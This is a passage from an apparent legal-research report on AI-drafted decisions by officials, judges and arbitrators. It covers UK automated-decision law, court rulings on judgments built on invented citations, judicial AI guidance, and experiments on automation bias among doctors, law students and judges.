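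British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but need not follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. The UK now has its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

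The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that human reviewers must not simply apply a system's recommendation routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it together with all the available input data and any other relevant factors. The regulator wrote this guidance under the earlier law, but it is still a sensible way to interpret the word "meaningful".

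A caseworker who reads the transcript, assesses the claim and writes the reasons would easily pass this test. The result is less clear for one who reads only the summary. They have not considered all the input data, since the transcript is the input, but they have still weighed the claim and chosen the outcome. The Act's criterion is human involvement in taking the decision, and a court would probably find enough of it here. A plain summary is also unlikely to count as profiling, because it restates what the claimant said without evaluating the person. So an ordinary summary would probably not make an asylum decision automated under either test. This could change if the same software also drafted the refusal and the caseworker approved it without checking.

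If a claimant did succeed, the Home Office would have to tell claimants about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they asked. Asylum interviews are also full of information about religion, politics, ethnicity and sexuality, which the law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows fully automated decisions based on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

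The data protection argument in the Open Rights Group opinion is easier to make because it relies on rights that apply whether or not a decision is automated. Personal data must be accurate, organisations must be open about how they use it, and people can ask to see it and have mistakes corrected. The barristers concluded that the Home Office would breach these rules if it produced an inaccurate summary, did not tell claimants about the tool, or refused to let them see the result. The law has an immigration exemption, but only where complying would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control, and the barristers could not foresee how showing people a summary of their own interviews would do that.

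The right to ask for a copy may be the most useful of these for an individual claimant. The Canadian visa applicants in *Mehrara* could not get the officer's working notes because the department deleted them every day. If the Home Office keeps its summaries, a claimant could obtain one and compare it with the transcript. If both the summary and the refusal letter left out the reference to the cousin's shop, that would be good evidence that the caseworker never considered it.

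## Judgments and arbitration awards drafted by AI

Someone who suspects that AI wrote the judgment against them usually has nothing to compare it with, because judges keep their drafts secret. An asylum claimant who obtains a Home Office summary, by contrast, can check it against the interview transcript. Before AI, courts had to decide how much of a judgment could be someone else's work when word processors made it easy for judges to copy from lawyers, and they were surprisingly tolerant of the copying.

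### A judgment in the winner's words

IG Markets, a trading firm, sued a father and son named Crinion after their trading in contracts for difference, a way of betting on price movements, lost more than €2 million. The son said his father had opened his accounts without permission, and the father said a company had done the trading. Judge Simon Brown heard the evidence in Birmingham in 2012, asked both sides for written closing arguments and found for IG Markets. He wrote his judgment by editing the Word file of the closing argument by IG Markets' barrister, and about 94% of the judgment's words came from that argument. According to Further or Alternatively's legal blog post *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013), the Crinions pointed out that the properties of the judgment's file still named the barrister as its author.

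The Crinions appealed in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013). The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports their lawyers' argument that nobody could know whether Brown had considered the case independently, so what mattered was the impression his judgment gave. Lord Justice Underhill called Brown's method "thoroughly bad practice" but did not accept that he had failed to assess the merits for himself. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) explains that the judges found just about enough of Brown's own material to suggest he had engaged with the Crinions' arguments, and they dismissed the appeal. It probably helped that Underhill had seen nothing to suggest the Crinions ever had a real defence.

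New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the ruling: a judge may make extensive use of a barrister's submissions, even for the reasoning that decides the case, but must acknowledge it and make clear that he has fully considered the other side's arguments. Sir Stephen Sedley, the third judge, thought that the main purpose of a reasoned judgment is arguably to explain to the losing party why they lost. The winner's closing argument does this poorly because its author was trying to persuade the judge, not the loser.

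Further or Alternatively found the result odd. If the judge's own 6% made this a proper judgment, other judges could save a lot of time the same way, and if the judgment was defective, the court should not have let it stand. But the significance of the 6% depends on what it contains. In a 10,000-word judgment, 6% is 600 words, which is enough to answer two weak defences or to correct the punctuation throughout. Some of Brown's changes were apparently stylistic, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of how hard he thought.

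In the same month, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, about a boy who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' submissions. Lee (2026) sets out the court's test in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against*. Courts presume that judges are impartial and have done their job, and copying displaces that presumption only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. The presumption held in this case because the judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments, which suggested that he had not simply adopted their submissions. The Supreme Court still reversed several of his findings of liability, but because of the evidence rather than the copying.

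A judge could fail this test by copying mistakes. Suppose every witness said that a doctor arrived at 5 pm, but the winner's closing argument says 3 pm and the judgment repeats it. That suggests the judge did not check the point against the evidence. If the judgment also accepts everything else in the closing argument and never mentions the loser's best argument, a reasonable person might well conclude that nobody had decided the case independently. Copying 94% of a document would then matter less than the lack of anything that only the judge could have contributed.

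An AI draft is less objectionable than a barrister's in one respect, because it does not come from the other side. But the Crinions had the original and could measure how much of it Brown had copied, whereas litigants never see an AI draft and have to look for mistakes that a judge would be unlikely to make without it.

### Twelve errors in Johannesburg

When Mr L and Ms O divorced in 2019, he agreed to pay for their two children's private schooling. By November 2025 he had stopped paying the fees, and he asked the High Court in Johannesburg to move the children to a cheaper school. An acting judge refused and ordered that they stay where they were. In March 2026 the acting judge gave a second judgment, putting the order into effect while Mr L tried to appeal.

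Shortly before a hearing about the second judgment, Mr L's lawyers filed a note listing errors in its citations. Ms O's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate. The senior librarian of the local advocates' society confirmed it, and Justice Opperman, one of the three judges hearing the appeal, asked a court researcher to check it too. Opperman's judgment in *FJL v TGO* (High Court of South Africa, 2026) contains a table of twelve errors. Most involve real cases with wrong references. One reference dated a 2024 decision to 2021 and led to an unrelated case. The acting judge also cited a real case correctly but attributed to it a passage assembled from two others. *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which the second judgment cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. The acting judge had attributed some of the references to Ms O's junior barrister, but none of the faulty ones appeared in her written argument.

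Justices Wright and Mahosi held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately, calling AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for *Lubbe*. Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, who had not yet had a chance to explain. Opperman would have held that Mr L's constitutional rights had been infringed if it had been possible to conclude that AI had generated the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine". Section 34 of South Africa's constitution entitles everyone to have a court or another independent tribunal decide their legal disputes in a fair public hearing.

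This statement does not bind later courts, because Opperman was describing a case that nobody had proved and did not need the point to decide the appeal. In *The right to a human judge*, the law firm Webber Wentzel nonetheless believes it is the first South African judicial statement that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional, and expects later courts to find it persuasive.

After the discovery by Mr L's lawyers, Opperman reconsidered the application using real authorities but reached the same result as the acting judge, and Mr L had to pay the costs. Opperman also announced plans to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. A court on judicial review generally cannot repair an official's decision by reconsidering the matter itself, so an official's invented authorities are more likely to lead to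 a fresh decision. Opperman mentioned *Molawa*, a 2026 case in which a South African court paused disciplinary proceedings until it could review rulings by a chairperson who had cited non-existent cases.

Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had taken a much stricter view in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, declaring that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result. Opperman quoted this at length but did not apply it, and counsel for both Mr L and Ms O accepted that the acting judge's order was not a nullity. The Indian rule is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it would invalidate a carefully reasoned judgment because of one false footnote, and it does not apply to a judgment that a machine wrote entirely from real cases.

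### The judge's oath and the secrecy of drafting

South African courts presume that judges keep their oath to administer justice in accordance with the constitution and the law. Like the Canadian presumption that visa officers have considered the whole file, this puts the burden on the challenger, but the challenger has even less evidence to draw on. Webber Wentzel notes that only cogent evidence can displace the presumption, and that the most obvious source, the drafting process, is confidential. Judges account for their decisions through the reasons they publish and do not disclose what their clerks and researchers contributed.

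The presumption stops every losing party from demanding an inquiry into how the judge worked, and secrecy protects judges who might otherwise hesitate to write a draft that they could later abandon. Together, however, the two rules mean that a litigant can usually detect reliance on AI only when the AI makes a mistake and the judge misses it. If a judge corrects every citation in a draft but never questions its conclusion, the judgment will show no sign of that reliance. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, expects language models to keep improving rapidly. If models invent fewer cases, litigants will get better judgments but lose the main evidence that a judge relied too heavily on a model.

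It would help if judges disclosed their use of AI, but Webber Wentzel knows of no binding rule anywhere that requires them to. New Zealand's guidance says they need not, whereas Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 say that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted with. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. The description would have to be fairly specific to be useful, because "AI assisted with drafting" would not show whether the judge had reached a conclusion before reading the draft.

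### The award that a Quebec court set aside

Centre de Santé Osman, which runs a care home in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for places it had kept available. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman then had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but its trade association did not send the notice until August 2024. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten. He heard the case for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

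Jeanniot's award relied on one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan found that the article was untraceable and that the four decisions did not exist. The references given for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The authority argued that nobody could conclude without expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a claimant in a civil case only has to show that something is more likely than not.

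Under Quebec law, a court cannot set aside an arbitration award because it is wrong, even about the law, but it may do so if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan first asked whether there had been a significant breach of that procedure, rather than of a formality that could not have affected the outcome. He then weighed the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how much it had affected the award.

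The parties had not agreed on any rule about AI, so Sheehan had to explain why using it to write the reasons could be a breach. People who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan also quoted an earlier Quebec judgment, which observed that decision-makers often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. On this view, an arbitrator who lets someone else write the reasons misses a chance to change his mind, even if he reads the result.

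Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks, translators and the parties' written arguments, provided that they remain responsible for the drafting. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. Because the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

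The finding that Jeanniot did not check his sources is hard to dispute. Someone who looks up every citation and misses one false citation in ten would miss five out of five about once in 100,000 times, if the misses are independent. But Jeanniot may still have decided the case himself after the hearing and then asked a tool to find support. His conclusion was defensible, since even Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar contractual notice period. The ruling is easier to justify on the ground that the job the parties gave Jeanniot included writing and checking the reasons than on the ground that a machine chose the outcome.

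Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a law firm's commentary, takes the judgment to mean that adjudicators may not leave the drafting of a decision to any AI device. Sheehan was more cautious, saying that not every award written with AI, or containing false references, should be treated the same way, for instance if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue. He also left open whether a court hearing an appeal or judicial review might uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite such a breach. A welfare claimant or visa applicant therefore cannot assume that the ruling would help them.

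### What judges may use AI for

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had cited invented cases. The province's courts then jointly adopted ten pages of guidelines, which Lee describes. The guidelines let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information in a specified set of sources, and for administrative work. Judges may not use it for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or drafting reasons.

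The Quebec guidelines therefore allow judges to give their own drafts to an AI tool but not to have the tool draft for them. This protects the drafting stage, when people discover their mistakes, according to the judgment Sheehan quoted. Even the permitted uses are limited for now, because the courts have no approved secure tool and judges must not put draft judgments into commercial ones. The guidelines do not require judges to disclose their use of AI, so litigants cannot directly find out whether a judge complied.

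The guidance for judges in England and Wales, reissued on 31 October 2025, is more permissive. It does not ban AI drafting outright, but it makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue in their own names. Judges must check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before they rely on it, and must not enter confidential information into a public chatbot. They are "not generally obliged" to describe their research or preparatory work, including any they did with AI.

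The English approach depends on how well judges check AI output. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, defends wide use of AI tools but doubts that judges will always check their output properly. Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions hard to draw, because a tool can give advice much faster than a judge can verify it. A judge with 1,000 proposed decisions to review will inevitably come under pressure to approve them. A judge can also meet the duty to check accuracy, by confirming that every case in a draft exists and supports the sentence that cites it, without asking whether a different argument should have won.

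### Why the courts did not speak of fettering

Sheehan and Opperman had little reason to mention fettering, because the decisions before them left little or no discretion. Jeanniot had to apply the national agreement as written and could not add to it or change it. Only the health authority and the trade association could extend the deadline, by agreeing in writing. In Johannesburg, whether exceptional circumstances existed was a question of fact. South African law is unsettled on whether a judge who finds such circumstances, and the necessary harm, still has discretion to refuse to enforce the order. Opperman merely assumed that this discretion exists.

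Delegation and the right to be heard fit these cases better because they apply even when the law allows only one answer. A litigant who will plainly lose is still entitled to have the right person decide. Sheehan connected the two ideas through the maxim "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has not really had a hearing unless the person who listened also makes the decision. Osman and its association had also alleged a breach of the right to be heard, but they withdrew that argument at the hearing, so Sheehan did not rule on it.

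He came closest to the language of fettering when he listed AI's general risks. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, and that such rigidity is incompatible with discretionary decisions. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, repeats the point. This description fits a fixed scoring program better than a language model, which can produce different reasons and even different outcomes from the same file. Any rigidity is more likely to come from the instructions an office gives the model, or from a judge who never departs from its drafts.

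Consent can remove part of the objection to delegation. Vos describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes argued only on documents. The tool evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. Parties who choose this service have agreed that AI will write the first draft, so under Sheehan's test the draft would not breach the procedure. But they have also agreed to human review, and an arbitrator who approved the draft without reading it would deprive them of that review.

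A fettering argument would be most useful where a judge has clearly worked on the draft. Suppose a judge has the power to suspend a thief's prison term, and a tool drafts reasons for an immediate term of twelve months. The judge corrects the facts, rewrites half the paragraphs and reduces the term to ten months, but does not consider suspending it because she assumes the tool has settled that question. She has given up part of her discretion, but it would be difficult to argue that she had delegated the decision or failed to hear the defendant, because she presided over the hearing and the judgment contains far more of her own work than Brown's did.

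The argument would fail if the judge had thought about suspending the sentence and agreed with the draft, and it would be weak if she had merely overlooked the option. The defendant would need evidence of her attitude to the draft, such as a note telling her clerk to keep the recommended sentence and tidy up the rest. The secrecy of drafting would normally keep such a note out of court.

Officials have no such general secrecy, and their decisions more often involve discretion, so the argument is more likely to succeed against them. In Canada, it could also fill the gap that Sheehan left. A court on judicial review might excuse an official who let AI write the reasons for an otherwise reasonable decision. But under *Stemijon*, being otherwise reasonable does not excuse a decision based on a policy alone. A claimant who proved that an official had treated an AI draft as binding could ask the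 court to extend that rule to drafts, even if the official had changed much of the wording.

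## Experiments on what reviewers notice when they start from an AI draft

If an AI draft proposes prison and the judge therefore never thinks of suspending the sentence, the judge has considered fewer outcomes than the law allows. Researchers have tested whether AI drafts and recommendations narrow people's thinking in this way, mostly with doctors and law students. Most of their experiments count mistakes, which only partly measures this narrowing.

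### What would count as evidence of narrowing

Reviewers who start from a draft might miss more errors, raise fewer points of their own, or reach more uniform outcomes than reviewers who start from the file. Any of these could be evidence that the draft narrows their judgment, but only with a comparison group. Suppose 100 caseworkers receive an asylum interview transcript along with a draft that omits the police visit to the cousin's shop, and 40 of them never mention the visit. If 35 out of another 100 caseworkers who had only the transcript also fail to mention it, the draft made little difference. The Home Office's pilot of asylum summaries had a comparison group, but specialists removed the bad summaries first, so the pilot could not test whether omissions in a summary cause caseworkers to miss facts.

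Uniform outcomes are the most ambiguous sign that reviewers' judgment has narrowed. Fifty officials who treat similar applicants alike may be applying a policy consistently. Their agreement is evidence of narrowing only if they agree because they have all overlooked the same thing.

Psychologists knew long before language models that people who see a number first give answers closer to it than they otherwise would, an effect called anchoring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several experiments in which professional judges showed this effect. A draft that proposes twelve months in prison could therefore pull a judge towards twelve months. But anchoring differs from narrowing, because an anchored judge may consider every fact and every available sentence and still choose a term too close to the first number she saw.

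### Doctors who corrected AI drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages. The doctors received an AI draft of each reply, which they could edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary for clinicians, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so a single obscure mistake does not explain the average, and only one doctor addressed all four errors. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

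The summary mentions no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies. This matters more for omissions than for false statements, because a busy doctor might forget the same warning without a draft but would be unlikely to invent the same false statement. The simulation is therefore better evidence that reviewers let a draft's mistakes through than that drafts make them overlook things they would have raised. It also suggests that the officer who approved Kémy Adé's refusal, which described somebody else's job, may not have been unusually careless.

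NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to ask ChatGPT for advice, which about 70% did. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly gave some doctors error-free advice and others advice with serious errors inserted. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias when they use the model voluntarily. It found that they do, as those who received the errors scored significantly lower.

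Both groups in the trial had access to AI, so AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, is misleading when it calls the gap between their scores a "reduction from AI exposure". It reports an average score of 84.9% for the control group and 14 percentage points less for the other group. The control group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores. If doctors with no advice would have scored 78%, for example, correct advice added about seven points and wrong advice removed about seven. The trial does show that wrong advice led trained doctors to worse conclusions than correct advice did.

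An earlier study of radiologists found a larger gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. The study used one-line suggestions rather than written drafts, but its results give little reason to think that experience alone protects a reviewer.

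Offices that already use standard forms need to compare an AI draft with the form it would replace. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, made this comparison in a small pilot. A radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest scans. For some scans they edited a standard template that described a healthy patient, and for others a draft about the particular patient. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of them.

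The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. An independent radiologist found about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and about eleven in the 29 that began as templates. The difference in errors was not statistically significant, and three readers are too few to support firm conclusions. Acosta and three of the other researchers work part-time for a radiology AI company.

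The pilot is still useful because it takes into account the risks of starting from an ordinary template. The template described the heart, lungs and bones as normal until somebody changed it, so a radiologist who overlooked a growth would leave a false sentence in the report. A refusal template that reads "there are no exceptional circumstances" by default carries the same risk. An AI draft that mentions the applicant's disabled sister may narrow the reviewer's judgment less than that template would. But the pilot's software also highlighted abnormal findings in the draft, whether they were right or wrong. An abnormality missing from the draft had no highlight, so the radiologist had to find it on the scan.

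### Law students and default judgments

The experiment closest to an official's work concerned debt collection in Los Angeles. When someone is sued for a debt and does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the papers meet the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles manually review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, although the papers average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

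The researchers then built an assistant with the court's judges and staff. It marks each legal requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives an explanation, and links to the relevant quotations or tables in the case papers. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into two groups. Each student reviewed 12 cases against the same list of requirements, with up to ten minutes per case, but only one group saw the AI's recommendations.

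The students with recommendations were 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They gained most where the answer was buried in a long file. For example, they made 62% fewer errors in checking how much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They also caught 17 of 18 requests that went beyond the original complaint, while the unaided group caught 11. They caught 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, while the unaided group caught 13, but a difference of one could easily be chance.

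Worledge and colleagues also looked separately at the requirements the AI had got wrong. The assisted students corrected most of these mistakes, but unaided students tended to get slightly more of the same requirements right. This comparison, which the doctors' simulation lacked, suggests that the recommendations led a few students into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The effect was small, and the benefit of correct recommendations outweighed it.

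This is good evidence that a well-designed assistant can help reviewers check a file against a list of requirements, but much weaker evidence about discretion. Each requirement had a correct answer, and everything that counted was on the list, so the experiment could not detect whether students would overlook a relevant consideration outside it. Jeanell Hippolyte needed an official to consider circumstances that the Windrush policy did not mention. An assistant that checked her file perfectly against the policy would have confirmed the gap in her residence and perhaps made the refusal look more secure.

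The checklist may have helped even the students without AI. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students rejected 8 of the 11 cases with such defects. Worledge and colleagues think the explicit checklist and the extra time probably contributed to the difference. A template can therefore make reviewers consider more, at least where they would otherwise forget some of the requirements. The American judges in *Pickus* worried that a list draws attention away from matters that are not on it, and both effects can occur in the same decision.

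In an earlier experiment, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of passages, both, or neither. Highlighting made the students about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. The summaries changed none of the performance measures. Students who had both were faster than unaided students but slower than those with highlighting alone.

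A one-sentence summary cannot replace a legal complaint, so this result does not show that the longer summaries used by asylum caseworkers are harmless. The success of highlighting is more relevant to their work. Like the index that Open Rights Group's barristers proposed for asylum interviews, highlighting keeps the reader in the original document. It could still draw attention away from unmarked passages, but they would remain on the page.

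### Evidence that reviewers keep their own judgment

Outside simulations, many professionals make little use of AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption across pilots of such tools, and a nearly universal need to edit the drafts. People who ignore four out of five drafts clearly do not feel bound by them, but they may still miss errors in the drafts they use. An official whose office requires a draft in every case also cannot ignore it so easily.

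*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where researchers checked whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. They tried to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is strong evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against the chatbot occasionally narrowing what doctors consider, because one important omission in every 50 consultations would hardly change the notes overall.

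Before offices had language models, much of the research on officials used numerical predictions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In one study, however, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source it came from.

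A number contains much less for a reader to agree with than a fluent letter does, so these studies cannot settle how officials respond to drafts. They also compare deference to software with deference to people, which is a different question from the legal one. Officials who defer equally to both may show no automation bias but could still be deferring too much, as the housing minister in *Lavender* did when he unlawfully followed a human colleague.

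*Just like I thought* (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This may stop them from following bad advice, but it also means that a draft refusal could do the most harm when the reviewer is already inclined to refuse, because it would give them a reason to stop examining the case too soon.

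Judges have also departed from scores in real cases. Nielsen and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, where judges received risk scores for defendants but kept their discretion over sentences. The judges departed from the scores in favour of young defendants, and were less lenient towards Black defendants. These departures are good evidence that the judges did not treat the scores as binding, but a high rate of departures does not make an office's decisions fair.

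AI can sometimes lead people to consider more. *Better Together* (2025) reports a randomised field study of child protection workers who decided whether to investigate families. The algorithm made them less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers' own judgment prevented some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused. The paper suggests that algorithms may help by prompting richer discussion of important information or by reducing distractions. However, the workers were given a score rather than a draft, so they still had to find their own reasons.

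*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management tasks but took longer. They may have taken longer because the model gave them more options to think about, or because they had to type questions and read the answers.

### Deciding first

One obvious remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order in an experiment with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. The doctors answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the response of an AI system called CORA with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported the response and could change their own answer.

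The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's response. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. So they were still willing to change their minds after deciding first, though bad advice sometimes misled them. No group saw CORA's answer at the start, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helped. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question twice.

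*AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, compared the two orders. Doctors made better diagnoses than they did with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, so the trial gives no reason to fear that seeing the AI's opinion first cancels its benefits. But the trial measured diagnostic performance, and a doctor can reach the right diagnosis while considering fewer alternatives.

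A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI draft leaves a court with a record of their own view, whether or not deciding first improves the decision. The instructions that American disability judges give their decision writers provide a similar record. But deciding first requires the reviewer to read the file, so the office loses much of the time the tool would have saved.

### Links to sources, explanations and training

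Chanda and colleagues found that citations helped doctors accept good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

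The researchers did not assign supporting and unsupporting citations at random, and the last two groups are small. A wrong answer that comes with a convincing source would probably be more plausible even without it. Trusting a supported answer was also usually sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors rating it found support in a source, and on 66% of the others. Still, the result is a warning to offices that treat links as proof of checking. A doctor who followed the link, read the source and thought it supported the answer had done the check those offices expect, and could still abandon a correct view.

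The students in Los Angeles also had links to the documents, and on balance the assistant helped them. Links suited their task better, because a date or a balance either appears in the papers or does not. It is harder to judge whether an article on rosacea supports a particular treatment, and harder still to judge whether a family's circumstances are exceptional. Links also help much more with false statements than with omissions. A caseworker can click on "relatives had problems with the police" and confirm that the claimant said so, but there is no link for the visit to the cousin's shop, because the draft left it out.

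Explanations without sources seem to be less useful. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also reports Umerenkov and colleagues' finding that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. A draft decision consists largely of explanation, so its reasons may make a reviewer more confident in the outcome without making the outcome easier to check.

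Training has given mixed results. The doctors who received wrong advice from ChatGPT had all taken a long course on AI, so training evidently did not fully protect them, but the study had no untrained group to show how much it helped. In the largest study of training, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training.

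The specific training increased use of the tool fourfold. It also moved judges towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to verify. The Quebec courts allow, among other uses, improving text that a judge has already written, which leaves the judge's first view intact. Summarising is less safe, for the same reasons that apply to asylum interviews.

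At the median level of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the measured quality of judges' writing rose slightly. These results are evidence against an obvious decline in judging caused by AI assistance. But neither appeals nor writing quality would reliably reveal a narrowing in what judges consider. A litigant may not appeal because the judgment doesn't reveal that an argument was overlooked, or because an appeal costs too much, and a judgment can be well written without addressing every argument.

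### Untested remedies

None of these experiments gave reviewers alternative drafts, such as one granting an application and one refusing it. The idea is promising because the reviewer would have to choose between the drafts before approving a decision. The immigration minister in *Carrascalao* had a form that listed several outcomes but draft reasons for only one, and a second set of reasons would have made another outcome easier to take seriously. But if a tool wrote both drafts from the same incomplete summary, the reviewer still would not know what the summary had left out.

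Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people check, but these experiments did not test whether planting errors in everyday work keeps reviewers alert. An office could at least plant errors to find reviewers who do not check at all. A reviewer who catches one planted error in three, about the average in the patient-message simulation, has under a 2% chance of missing ten in a row, so ten straight misses would be good evidence that a reviewer is approving drafts unread. The office would have to correct the planted errors before sending any letter.

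Planting false facts in a draft would test only whether reviewers check facts. To test whether they also use their discretion, the office would have to plant a draft that states the facts correctly but refuses an applicant with a strong case for an exception. A reviewer who approved the refusal would fail this test, even if they had corrected the draft's spelling.

More time is the simplest remedy, but it has not been tested directly here either. The Los Angeles students had ten minutes per case, with or without AI assistance, while court staff usually spend four. Worledge and colleagues point out that a shorter limit might increase the benefit of AI, because unaided reviewers would run out of time. A shorter limit might also leave assisted reviewers no time to open the citations. An experiment that varied the limit could measure both effects, and would be particularly useful to offices that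 introduce drafting tools to cut the time per case.

### From experiments to officials

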